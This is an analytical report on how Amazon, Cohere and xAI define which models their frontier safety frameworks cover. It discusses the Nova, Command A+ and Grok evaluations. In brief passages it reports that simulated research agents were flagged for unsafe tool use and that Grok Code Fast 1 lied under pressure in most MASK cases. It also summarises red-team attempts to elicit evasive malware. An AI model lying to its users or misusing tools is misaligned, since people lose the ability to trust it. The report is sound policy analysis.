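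### Models that stay inside Amazon

Amazon promises to evaluate new frontier models during training as well as before deployment, so in principle it should learn about a dangerous model early. But it doesn't specify how often it will test during training. The main consequence of a bad result is that Amazon won't deploy the model, and in several places it promises only that the model won't be "publicly deployed".

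Suppose Amazon trains a model that can fully automate AI research, and uses it only internally. Once tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, Amazon has to protect the weights from theft. But the framework doesn't clearly prevent Amazon's researchers from using the model or training it further. This is odd for the research threshold in particular, because a company would probably get most of the use from such a model, and run most of the risk, before anyone outside had access. OpenAI's framework at least requires the company to halt development at its Critical level.

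### Updates and customers' versions

Amazon will test a deployed model again before "any major updates that could meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities". As at Google DeepMind, staff have to judge whether an update qualifies before they run the tests. Amazon doesn't specify whether it compares the update with the previous version or with the last one it tested, so a series of small updates may never trigger another evaluation. The word "underlying" also seems to exclude gains from better tools or from running many copies of a model together.

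Customers can also change a model. Amazon writes that it trains its models to withstand malicious fine-tuning, but it doesn't offer to test the versions customers make. Amazon's technical report on Nova Premier, its most capable model in 2025, presents the model as a "teacher" from which customers can distill their own versions of the smaller Nova models. Those versions would usually know less than Premier, so an evaluation of Premier is a reasonable guide to them, though a poorer one if a customer adds its own specialist data.

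### The Nova Premier evaluation

Amazon has published two evaluations under the framework, both more detailed than one would expect from the framework. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) compared Premier with the older Nova Pro and concluded that Premier was safe to release.

The most worrying results were in biology. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, asked Premier 120 questions about synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems, and three experts independently scored each answer. Premier refused 17 percent of the questions and partly deflected another 18 percent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that Premier routinely showed an ability "necessary but not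 sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons, and described its analysis as limited and exploratory.

Premier showed more knowledge of cybersecurity than Nova Pro but was no better at solving 40 hacking challenges. Amazon's security staff also tried to get Premier to write malware that would evade detection and to find flaws in old versions of open-source programs. They reported that the model or its filters stopped such conversations when they became advanced.

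To test Premier on AI research, Amazon used RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning tasks. METR examined transcripts from six of the tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. Amazon also ran 100 simulated research projects in which copies of the model worked together or competed. Automated judges flagged 32.2 percent of the Premier agents for problems such as unsafe use of tools, compared with 17.4 percent of the Nova Pro agents. Amazon reviewed the flagged cases and found none that crossed a threshold.

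The framework calls for a maximal capability evaluation, which should establish what the model can do if an attacker gets past its content filters. These tests only partly did that. In one hacking challenge, the filters blocked Premier before it could write the final attack, so the result doesn't show whether the model could have finished. METR noticed that filters were also active in the simulations and recommended repeating some tests without them.

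### The Nova 2.0 Lite evaluation

The second evaluation covers Nova 2.0 Lite, a smaller and cheaper model released on 2 December 2025, which Amazon also calls Nova 2 Lite. Eight weeks later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) reported its results alongside those for the two earlier models. All scores in the table are percentages.

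| Test | What the model has to do | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge | 82 | 84 | 82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | The same for chemistry | 63 | 66 | 71 |
| ProtocolQA | Fix an error in a laboratory procedure | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| BioLP-bench | Find and explain such errors in writing | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Solve problems in difficult virology work | 15 | 30 | 29 |
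| Cybench, unguided | Solve hacking challenges alone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Cybench, guided | Solve them with step-by-step guidance | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |

Lite was about as capable as Premier in biology and somewhat better at chemistry and hacking. In hacking, it was far behind leading models such as Claude Opus 4.6. But it scored higher on the virology test than expert virologists, who average 22.1 percent even with internet access. Answering multiple-choice or troubleshooting questions is far from making a weapon, but weakness at hacking was no reason to skip the biology tests for Lite, just as it was no reason to skip them for Meta's Muse Spark.

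Nemesys ran a much larger study this time, with nearly 800 participants, to measure how much Lite helped people plan an attack. It judged Lite to be below the overall threshold for weapons of mass destruction, but found that the model gave "meaningful" help with the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack. Amazon responded by extending its filters and monitoring for the relevant topics.

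For cybersecurity, Amazon's testers connected Lite to Hack The Box, a training platform with realistic company networks. They tested it alone, then with extra context where it had failed, and finally as an assistant to a human. They found a marginal improvement in cloud security tasks and no sign that the model would let a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new flaws.

Lite also did poorly at AI research. One RE-Bench task required it to design and train a language model using only a short list of permitted operations, but it kept refining the design and overlooked the training. METR again concluded that the model had not crossed the research threshold, relying mainly on results that Amazon supplied. Amazon also told METR how well the tests had drawn out Lite's abilities and the longest that staff could have been using the model before its release. METR evidently considered internal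 use relevant to the risk, though Amazon's framework barely addresses it.

### "Every release"

Both papers state that the framework requires "every release" to undergo a risk assessment before deployment, but the framework requires evaluations only for new frontier models and major updates. The papers come from Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team, so they are good evidence of how the staff who do the testing understand the policy. However, the papers can't amend the policy, and Amazon's publications don't show an assessment for every release.

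| Models | Type | Published evaluation under the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | Language models, first generation | None apparent; Pro appears in both papers for comparison |
| Nova Canvas and Reel | Image and video generators | None apparent |
| Nova Premier | Largest first-generation model | July 2025 |
| Nova Sonic and Nova 2 Sonic | Speech models | None apparent |
| Nova 2.0 Lite | Smaller reasoning model | January 2026 |
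| Nova 2 Pro | Larger reasoning model | None apparent |
| Nova 2 Omni | Accepts and produces several media | None apparent |
| Nova Act | Agent that operates websites | Covered indirectly by the Lite evaluation |

Some of these gaps are easy to explain. Most of the first-generation models came out in December 2024, before the framework existed, and an image generator is unlikely to help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Amazon may also have tested some models without publishing the results. But in the framework, Amazon promises to publish safety information with the launch of each frontier model, and if every Nova model counts as one, it has published little of that information.

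Nova 2 Pro and Omni are harder cases. Amazon's technical report on Nova 2 describes a family that runs from "cost-effective everyday reasoning to frontier-level intelligence". Lite is presumably at the everyday end, yet it is the one with a published evaluation. This is probably because Krishna and colleagues, in the Lite paper, promise safety reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available", and Amazon had offered Omni only as a preview. The framework refers to "deployment", which seems to include a preview for paying customers, but Amazon publishes reports only when models become generally available.

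Nova Act runs on a custom version of Lite, and Krishna and colleagues call the Lite results "indicative" of that version. OpenAI made much the same argument about its Pro models. This inference is fairly safe for biology, since training a model to click through websites shouldn't teach it virology. It is less safe for hacking, where skill with software tools is part of the danger.

### How an open term helped, and how it could hurt

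A definition like Nvidia's, or a strict reading of the Seoul definition, would have excluded both Premier and Lite. Because Amazon had no definition, its staff could test both models without first arguing about whether they were capable enough to count as frontier models. The testing was worthwhile because, without the Nemesys study, Amazon might not have known that Lite could help plan a radiological attack, and it would have had less reason to extend the filters.

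But the framework didn't plainly require the tests on Lite, and Amazon could decline to test the next model of the same kind without breaking a promise. It would only have to say that the model wasn't a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The two evaluations make that harder. Amazon described Lite as "frontier-scale" and tested it under the framework, so it would struggle to explain why a stronger general-purpose model didn't need testing. That pressure is reputational and could fade as the company's staff and products change.

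Amazon could have kept the benefit without the risk by defining "frontier model" broadly, for example as any general-purpose model it offers to customers. Its own researchers already believe the framework says something close to this.

### From Nova to Ergo

In July 2026, Amazon was scaling back work on Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel to concentrate on a new frontier model, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026), which cited Business Insider. Amazon scheduled Premier for retirement on 14 September, and Canvas and Reel for the end of that month. It planned to continue work on Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic and Nova Act. With Premier gone, only one of the two published evaluations concerns a model that Amazon still develops.

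Amazon doesn't seem to have revised the framework to match its new strategy. It promised to revisit the document at least once a year and update it as necessary, so it may have reviewed it and changed nothing. But parts of the text are out of date. Amazon lists its "AGI SF Lab" among its investments in safety research, and in July it closed its AGI Lab, apparently the same one, as 李 reported in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*. In September the company called for "rigorous testing" of AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Enters AI Safety Fray, Calls For "Rigorous Testing," Safeguards* (2026), but no new framework appears to have followed.

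There is also little sign of a legal document that would fill the gap. Amazon has published a summary of Lite's training data, which AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026) assesses for clarity and completeness, but the summary does not affect which models get safety tests. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that California requires developers to publish a framework if they have over $500 million in revenue and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Amazon easily meets the revenue test, so whether the requirement applies to it depends on its training compute.

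Amazon released the new model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. It published the weights and described Ergo as a "frontier open-weights model" for software engineering and agents (Amazon, 2026). *Amazon Ergo* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion at a time, and that the Amazon executive Peter DeSantis conceded it was behind the best closed models.

Whether Ergo is a frontier model depends on the definition, which Amazon never wrote. In Amazon's own results, Ergo scored 74.2 on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 71.2 and just behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On a benchmark of scientific work, it scored 21.3 to Fable's 70.2. At least one closed model beat it on each of the twelve benchmarks in the comparison. Ergo is not a frontier model if it has to match the best overall, but it arguably is if matching most of the leaders at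 coding is enough, and it almost certainly is if the baseline is Amazon's earlier models. Amazon's use of the word "frontier" in the announcement is also a reason to think the framework covers Ergo, although the company could reply that it meant the frontier of open-weight models.

The Lite paper promises further safety reports on "the Nova family", which may not include Ergo because it doesn't carry the Nova name. The launch comparison includes benchmarks for coding, machine learning, science and office work, but none for help with weapons. If a full evaluation of Ergo takes as long to appear as Lite's did, people will have been downloading the model for eight weeks by then. When Nemesys found a problem with Lite, Amazon could strengthen the filters on its own servers, but it can't do that for copies of Ergo that people have already downloaded.

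## Cohere's framework without catastrophic-risk thresholds

Like Amazon, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, doesn't define "frontier model". The omission matters much less in Cohere's case because its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* seems to use the phrase only in the title, and its promises concern "our models" in general. Cohere limits its promises through the risks it considers. It sets no level of dangerous ability, in biology or any other subject, at which it must add safeguards or hold a model back.

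Cohere (2025) announced the framework on 11 February 2025 as part of its commitments from the Seoul summit. The document is labeled version 1.0, and Cohere doesn't appear to have published a later one.

### Many models, few risks

Cohere's framework appears to cover all of its models. An industry baseline would exempt most of them, because they have generally trailed the leading ones. A few duties apply only to bigger releases, such as having an outside firm try to break into the software before "significant model releases", a term Cohere doesn't define.

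Cohere divides the risks from its models into malicious use, such as generating content for cybercrime, and harmful output in ordinary use, such as an inaccurate answer that hurts someone. It then rates how likely and how severe each harm would be in the workplaces where its customers use the models. The table gives its four examples.

| Harm | Setting | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarizing resumes for hiring managers | High | High |
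| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Stories involving child sexual abuse | Prompting a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Prompting a model for code | Low | High to very high |

Cohere rates the two malicious uses as unlikely because businesses usually control how employees use their systems. It acknowledges that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot.

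Cohere describes how other developers set thresholds for potentially catastrophic abilities, such as self-replication or help with biological attacks, and explains why it doesn't. When it decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it considers risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". In its announcement, Cohere said more bluntly that it was "not focused on speculative risks".

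Of the twelve frameworks METR compared, only Cohere's is listed under none of three headings: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment, and conditions for halting development. Stelling and colleagues gave it the lowest overall score of the twelve, 8 percent, but the highest score for prioritizing severe and probable risks, largely because Cohere publishes ratings like those in the table. Cohere ranks harms by a fairly clear method but leaves out the largest ones.

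The lack of catastrophic-risk thresholds is hard to reconcile with Cohere's promise at Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risks. Cohere could reply that the promise covers only frontier models as the Seoul text defines them, and that it has no such models. But it doesn't make that argument in the framework, and the argument would be awkward in a document with "frontier model" in its title.

### The no-regression rule

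Cohere does have a rule for deciding when to release a model. It considers a model safe to launch when tests show "no significant regressions compared to our previously launched model versions". It calls this its "bright line". The process has three steps:

1. As a launch approaches, Cohere tests the model's performance and safety.
2. If the model does worse than earlier versions, Cohere investigates and fixes the problem before deployment.
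3. The Chief Scientist, to whom the chief executive has delegated the final decision, judges whether the model is ready.

One of the tests is BOLD, a public benchmark for bias. Another came from an exercise in which Cohere's testers reworded safety instructions to see whether a model would still follow them. Cohere turned the results into a test for later models.

Within its scope, the rule is useful because training can make a model more capable while damaging its safeguards, and a developer that tests only for new abilities may not notice. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did worse on an academic jailbreak test than the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. A rule like Cohere's would have required OpenAI to find out why, whether or not GPT-4.1 was a frontier model.

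But the line is less clear than Cohere suggests, because Cohere doesn't specify how large a regression has to be to count as significant, or which earlier version a new model is compared with. If that is always the previous version, small declines in safety can add up unnoticed, much as small gains in ability can add up without setting off a trigger. Comparing each model with the best earlier score would prevent this.

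### A dangerous model that passes

The rule has a bigger problem, which is that it looks only for things that have got worse. Suppose the hypothetical company Alder adopts it. Alder's current model can answer 20 percent of a set of difficult questions about work with dangerous viruses. Its next model can answer 60 percent. These are the results, with higher scores better on the first four tests:

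| Test | Current model | New model | Significant regression? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment of different groups | 91 | 92 | No |
| Refusing harmful requests | 95 | 95 | No |
| Answering harmless requests | 97 | 97 | No |
| Writing secure code | 80 | 83 | No |
| Answering questions about dangerous viruses | 20 | 60 | No, if Alder tests it at all |

The new model passes. Alder doesn't have to run the virus test, because the rule doesn't call for tests of dangerous abilities. If Alder runs it anyway, the new model scores higher, which is an improvement in performance in the ordinary sense. Alder could count a rise in dangerous knowledge as a regression in safety, but Cohere's wording doesn't require that.

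The steady refusal score is also misleading. Suppose people ask each model 100 of these questions, and each refuses 95. The current model answers 20 percent of the remaining five correctly and the new model answers 60 percent, so the amount of dangerous help triples from one correct answer to three even though the refusal rate is the same. If people can download the models and remove their refusals, the current model answers 20 of the 100 questions correctly and the new one answers 60.

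Anthropic and Google DeepMind also compare new models with their own earlier ones, but they use the comparison to decide whether a model needs further testing. Under Anthropic's old rule, a jump like the one in Alder's virus score could have required a comprehensive assessment. Cohere requires a new model to be at least as safe as the earlier one, so it delays the launch if safety declines, but a jump in ability has no consequence.

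A developer can easily do both, because the earlier model and many of the tests would be the same. It would have to add some tests of dangerous abilities and respond to large changes in either direction.

### Cohere's reasons

Cohere's first reason for leaving out catastrophic-risk thresholds was that the evidence was immature. It wrote that studies of these risks often lacked clear accounts of how harm would occur. Its main example was biology, where it said researchers had neglected the steps beyond getting information and hadn't systematically compared language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

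*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) has since made that comparison in a laboratory with 153 novices. It found no significant difference in how many completed a set of tasks modeling virus production (5.2 percent with language models, 6.6 percent with only the internet), though those with language models tended to get further. On computer-based biology tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

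Cohere was right that answering questions about biology is very different from doing biology. But uncertainty about a risk is a poor reason not to check for it. A threshold would require little beyond some routine testing if Cohere's models are nowhere near being able to help with a biological attack, and the company would learn from those tests if they are closer than it thinks.

The exclusion is less stable than it looks because "today" is ambiguous. If it means February 2025, the list of risks stays fixed until Cohere edits the document. If it means the day of each release, the list grows as tests improve, and biological risk may already be on it. Amazon has measured its Nova models' knowledge of hazardous biology with several benchmarks. These measure knowledge and not the likelihood of an attack, as Cohere could point out, but bias benchmarks likewise don't measure how many people lose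 a job because of a model.

Cohere's other reasons are that its customers control who uses its models, and that harm depends on context. Both are reasonable for the customers it describes. A bank that runs a model on its own servers knows its employees, can log what they ask, and can fire them. There, discrimination in hiring is a more likely harm than bioterrorism, and it makes sense for Cohere to put more effort into preventing it.

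Cohere's framework leaves a lot to the customer. In fully private deployments, Cohere has no access to the customer's data, so it can't watch for misuse itself. It monitors use and closes abusive accounts only where it has "direct visibility". Elsewhere, it works with customers to help them understand that they are responsible for monitoring. Cohere also writes that what counts as acceptable "must be adapted to the customer context", and it offers to help customers run additional tests. A cautious customer may therefore get more protection than the no-regression rule provides, but people who aren't customers have no such arrangement with Cohere.

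### Command A+

On 20 May 2026, Cohere released its most powerful language model, Command A+, and let anyone download the weights (*Introducing Command A+*, 2026). The model has 218 billion parameters, of which it uses 25 billion at a time, and its most compressed version runs on a single high-end Nvidia chip. Cohere's model card on Hugging Face showed 86,408 downloads of that version in one month.

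The license is Apache 2.0, which lets people use, modify and redistribute the model for almost any purpose. VentureBeat, citing Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, reported that this was a first for the company. In the model's documentation, Cohere (2026) states that commercial customers must follow its Usage Policy, but mentions only the Apache license for people who download the open version.

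In its press release, Cohere (2026) described Command A+ as a model for critical infrastructure, governments and regulated industries, but the license doesn't limit it to them. When a person runs the model on rented hardware, Cohere can't see the prompts or close an account, and no employer enforces an acceptable use policy. In its framework, Cohere assigned malware a low likelihood because of such workplace controls.

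Under Cohere's framework, a model's risk depends on how it is used. If offering a model through a consumer chatbot would change its risk profile, making it available for public download should change it more. By this reasoning, Cohere should have assessed Command A+ for use by anyone. It may have done so, but it doesn't report such an assessment in the launch post, the documentation or the model card.

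Those three documents contain very little about safety. The documentation mentions that Cohere filtered toxic and harmful content from the training data, and lists Safety Modes, a feature that lets customers choose how strictly a model avoids sensitive content. None of the three gives safety test results, even for bias, although Cohere promises in its framework to run benchmarks such as BOLD on new versions and publish the results. Readers therefore can't check from these documents whether Command A+ met the no-regression rule, though Cohere may have published the results elsewhere.

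*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that Cohere reported tests for toxicity and bias but none for child safety or for severe risks such as weapons of mass destruction. Cohere's framework includes child sexual exploitation in its narrow list of risks, so the company had published less on this harm than the framework would suggest.

Cohere did report large gains in ability from its earlier Command A Reasoning to Command A+. Scores rose from 3 to 25 percent on Terminal-Bench Hard, a set of difficult command-line tasks, and from 37 to 85 percent on a test of customer service for a telephone company. The first gain is relevant to hacking, which also requires skill with command-line tools. Command A+ still failed three-quarters of the Terminal-Bench Hard tasks and may pose little danger, but a gain of that size is a good reason to test for hacking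 ability before releasing weights that nobody can take back. Under the no-regression rule, the gain counts only as progress.

Another developer, Reflection, did run such a test, though in biology. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial before the launch of its model Beam. Novices had five hours to plan how they would reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam or an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but the study was too small to establish this, and Reflection acknowledged that the results weren't statistically significant. It used the results as one input when it assessed how much biological risk the release would add.

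## xAI's four versions, from future models to Grok

Cohere's framework covers all of its models but leaves out the largest risks. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, addressed such risks in its first framework, which listed tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But that framework applied to no model that xAI had built or was building. The company has since rewritten it three times, and each version describes the covered models differently.

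| Date | Title | Models it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | Risk Management Framework (Draft) | "future AI systems not currently in development" |
| 20 August 2025 | Risk Management Framework | "AI models such as Grok" |
| 30 December 2025 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | "xAI's AI models, such as Grok" |
| 30 June 2026 | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok" |

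The June 2026 version appears to be the latest. SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026), and the AI business now calls itself SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) says the new name is a trading name of XAI LLC, which issued the June framework, so the change shouldn't affect the framework's promises.

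### A framework for models that didn't exist

xAI published the draft as the Paris summit opened, in time for the deadline it had accepted at Seoul. It expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development" and planned to release an update within three months. For simplicity, it then used the name "Grok" for those future systems alone. When xAI wrote that outside experts would attack Grok's safeguards, it was therefore promising nothing about the Grok that people could already use. Even xAI seems to have lost track of this definition. Elsewhere in the draft it wrote "We train Grok" to refuse dangerous requests, although by its own definition nobody was training Grok yet.

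The word "currently" is also ambiguous. xAI surely meant the day of publication, 10 February 2025, so the draft covers only models that xAI began developing after that date and excludes every model it was about to release. If "currently" meant the day someone reads the document, the draft would never cover anything, because xAI has to develop a model before releasing it.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, criticized xAI in May 2025 for not publishing an update within the three months, and for a draft that didn't apply to any existing model. xAI doesn't appear to have replied publicly. It published the update on 20 August, more than three months late.

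xAI did have some reason to exclude models that were nearly finished. It hadn't chosen its final tests or limits, and most of the limits in the draft were placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)". A company can't hold a model to a limit that it hasn't set. But other parts of the draft, such as testing before public deployment and attacks by outside experts, didn't depend on a number, and xAI could have applied them to its next release.

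### Whether the draft covered Grok 4

Only the draft existed when xAI released Grok 3 and Grok 4. Grok 3 was almost ready when xAI published the draft, so the draft plainly excluded it. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, four months after Grok 3 according to Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*. Someone reading the draft that month might have taken Grok 4 for one of the "future versions of Grok" that xAI gave as an example.

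The training dates, however, suggest that the draft never applied to any of the main Grok models xAI released while it was in force. In a data disclosure at the end of its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) reported that Grok 4 began training in about September 2024, five months before the draft. Grok 4 was therefore already in development on 10 February 2025, and the draft didn't cover it. The disclosure gives the same starting date for two later models, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. The first listed model to begin training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, but xAI had replaced the draft before releasing the model.

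xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, wrote that xAI had not answered questions about whether a card existed or would appear. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered whether the tests would have shown a need for more safeguards. Marks works for a competitor, but nobody outside xAI could answer that question at the time.

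xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, the same day as the new framework and about six weeks after the model's release. In it, xAI identified biology as the area of highest concern because the model did much better than human experts on some tests. The table compares the results with the example limits in the draft. All figures are percentages, and the results are for the version that xAI sold to developers.

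| Test | What it measures | Example limit in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 15 | 60 |
| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge | 65 | 87 |
| BioLP-bench | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 20 | 47 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 30 | 43 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Hazardous knowledge | 50 | 79 |
| MASK | Lying under pressure | 50 | 43 |

Grok 4 exceeded every example limit except the one for lying. It might still have passed under a binding version of the draft, because the limits may have been meant for models with safeguards on, and xAI removed Grok 4's safeguards for the tests of dangerous abilities. A limit of 65 percent on raw knowledge would have ruled out even GPT-4, a 2023 model that scored 82.2 percent on the WMDP biology questions. But if the draft had covered Grok 4, xAI would have had to decide what the limits meant before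 releasing it.

xAI wrote in the card that it had added filters against biological and chemical weapons because of the model's abilities. The results describe the versions that were available in August, so they don't show which safeguards Grok 4 had when people first used it in July.

### Limits without exceptions

In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) replaced the future systems of the draft with "AI models such as Grok". The new phrase describes what the framework is about more than it sets a test for coverage, but it has no baseline, and a model doesn't have to be new or especially capable. xAI also set its first actual limits for deploying a system:

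- The system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in an internal test on biology and chemistry.
- It must lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when someone pressures it to.

These limits are lenient, and a model's tendency to lie when instructed to is weak evidence of whether people could lose control of it. But the limits applied to every deployment, and within about a week xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that exceeded one of them by lying in 71.9 percent of cases on MASK. xAI argued that the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than Grok 4's and that few people would use it as a general assistant. Yet xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) notes that customers can use it as a general-purpose chat model.

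xAI didn't argue that the framework left out Grok Code Fast 1. It could have defended the release with another passage, which allows for cases where the benefits of a release outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. Still, the limit itself had no exception for coding models or weaker models, which is why outsiders could see that xAI had exceeded it. With a vaguer scope, the company could have replied that the limit didn't apply.

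### California and the word "frontier"

The December 2025 version made a smaller change to the scope, from "AI models such as Grok" to "xAI's AI models, such as Grok", making explicit that the framework concerns the company's own models. xAI also renamed the document and stated that it complied with California's new law on frontier AI, which took effect two days later. It replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, which required more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, with the law's somewhat broader one.

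This version has the widest scope of the four. It covers xAI's models without requiring them to be frontier models, and it addresses internal deployment separately. xAI wrote that it reviews catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before "extensive rollout" inside the company.

In June 2026, xAI (2026) added the word "frontier" without defining it. This probably changes little for the main Grok models, because the phrase "frontier AI models, such as Grok" includes them whatever their rank. That wording is useful for a company whose models are close to the best but not always ahead. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 scored about even with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a general index and just behind Anthropic's Fable 5. Musk predicted that the next model, Grok 4.7, would "exceed all current models", but Fable 5.1 beat it on four of seven benchmarks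 in the comparison SpaceXAI published when Grok 4.7 launched. Nvidia's definition would probably exclude Grok 4.7, even though xAI's wording covers it.

The new word matters more for smaller and specialized models. If SpaceXAI released another model like Grok Code Fast 1, it could say that the model wasn't a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. A critic could reply that the model is a Grok and that the framework names Grok. Both readings are possible because "Grok" refers to both the flagship and the whole family. This dispute could not have arisen under the December wording.

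On the other hand, "such as" makes Grok only an example, so the framework would still cover SpaceXAI's next flagship if it had a different name. Amazon's promise of safety reports on "the Nova family" would not cover a flagship released under another name.

### What xAI owes between yearly assessments

The June text uses the phrase "systemic risk", a term from the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, for large-scale dangers such as help with weapons or loss of control. Four passages bear on when xAI has to assess a model for them:

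- xAI "will" carry out a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year.
- It "may" run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points. These may include the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a use that materially increases risk, or a reason to think that an earlier judgment no longer holds.
- It evaluates whether the risks are acceptable before wider deployment, and these evaluations are "a precondition for release of our models for public use".
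- It will proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

Suppose a company called Alder adopts this text and completes a full assessment of its model A in July. In October it releases A2, a further-trained version of A. In February it releases B, which it trained from scratch. The next full assessment isn't due until the following July, when customers will have been using A2 for nine months and B for five.

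The precondition requires an evaluation of B before its release, and Alder can't rely on earlier results because it has none for B. The yearly assessment limits how long Alder can go without a full review. The precondition also requires some kind of evaluation at each public release, though Alder can decide how thorough it is.

A2 is a harder case because the release of an updated model is one of the trigger points at which Alder "may" run a smaller evaluation. Alder could conclude that testing A2 is optional and that it only needs to record its judgment that A's results still hold. The word "may" would be odd if every public release required new tests.

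On a stricter reading, A2 also needs its own evaluation. The precondition applies to "our models" and has no exception for updates. xAI also writes that it "conducts" evaluations of the model's abilities to decide whether risks are acceptable, without saying "may". The optional evaluations would then be extra checks, for instance after an incident or a change in use. This reading fits the text somewhat better, but xAI could have removed the doubt by writing "will" instead of "may" for updated models.

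On either reading, Alder's risks must be judged acceptable before each public release. A full assessment isn't required at that point. Nothing has to be published either, because xAI promises only to document its results.

xAI also gives no rule for telling an updated model from a new one. Google DeepMind's rule depends on the foundational training run. Under that rule, Grok 4.6 is probably an update, since SpaceXAI describes it as an extension of Grok 4.5. Grok 4.7 is a new model, because SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) states that it uses "a new, larger base model". The version numbers don't reflect this difference, since they rise by the same amount each time.

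The June text has weaker safeguards for internal deployment than the December text. It requires SpaceXAI to find the risks acceptable before using a model, but sets a definite deadline for the evaluations only when the company plans a wider release. The company already uses unreleased models for real work. It assigned an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that runs Grok. In five hours, the model tried 297 changes and proposed seven, three of which now run in the public chatbot. The December text would have required xAI to review the risks before using such a model extensively, but the June text has no equivalent step.

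### Which models have safety documentation

xAI has published a card for most of its main releases since August 2025, including some that it could have treated as minor. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports results on the same refusal test as Grok 4's card. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company calls the model an update to Grok 4 and Grok 3 but reports largely the same tests before deployment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) adds harmful manipulation to the dangerous abilities it assesses under the December framework.

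| Model | Framework in force at release | Date of safety card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Draft, which excluded it | None apparent |
| Grok 4 | Draft, which excluded it | 20 August 2025, about six weeks after release |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Grok 4 Fast | August 2025 | 19 September 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | August 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | December 2025 | 7 April 2026 |
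| Grok 4.5 | June 2026 | 14 July 2026, six days after release |
| Grok 4.6 | June 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Grok 4.7 | June 2026 | None apparent |

The last three models came out within twelve weeks of the June framework taking effect, so one yearly assessment could easily have missed all of them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July. Most of the results in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) are for the final version that customers received. Testing that version is better than testing an early copy, but SpaceXAI could have run such tests shortly before or after the launch.

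In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI writes that the June framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that the model's dangerous knowledge falls below them. But the framework contains no numbers, because xAI removed the two limits from August 2025 and did not publish new ones. Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the virology test, which SpaceXAI treats as one of its threshold tests. If that score is below the threshold, the threshold is more than three times the 22.1 percent that expert virologists average. SpaceXAI may have good reasons for setting it there, but readers can't check the threshold because it hasn't been published.

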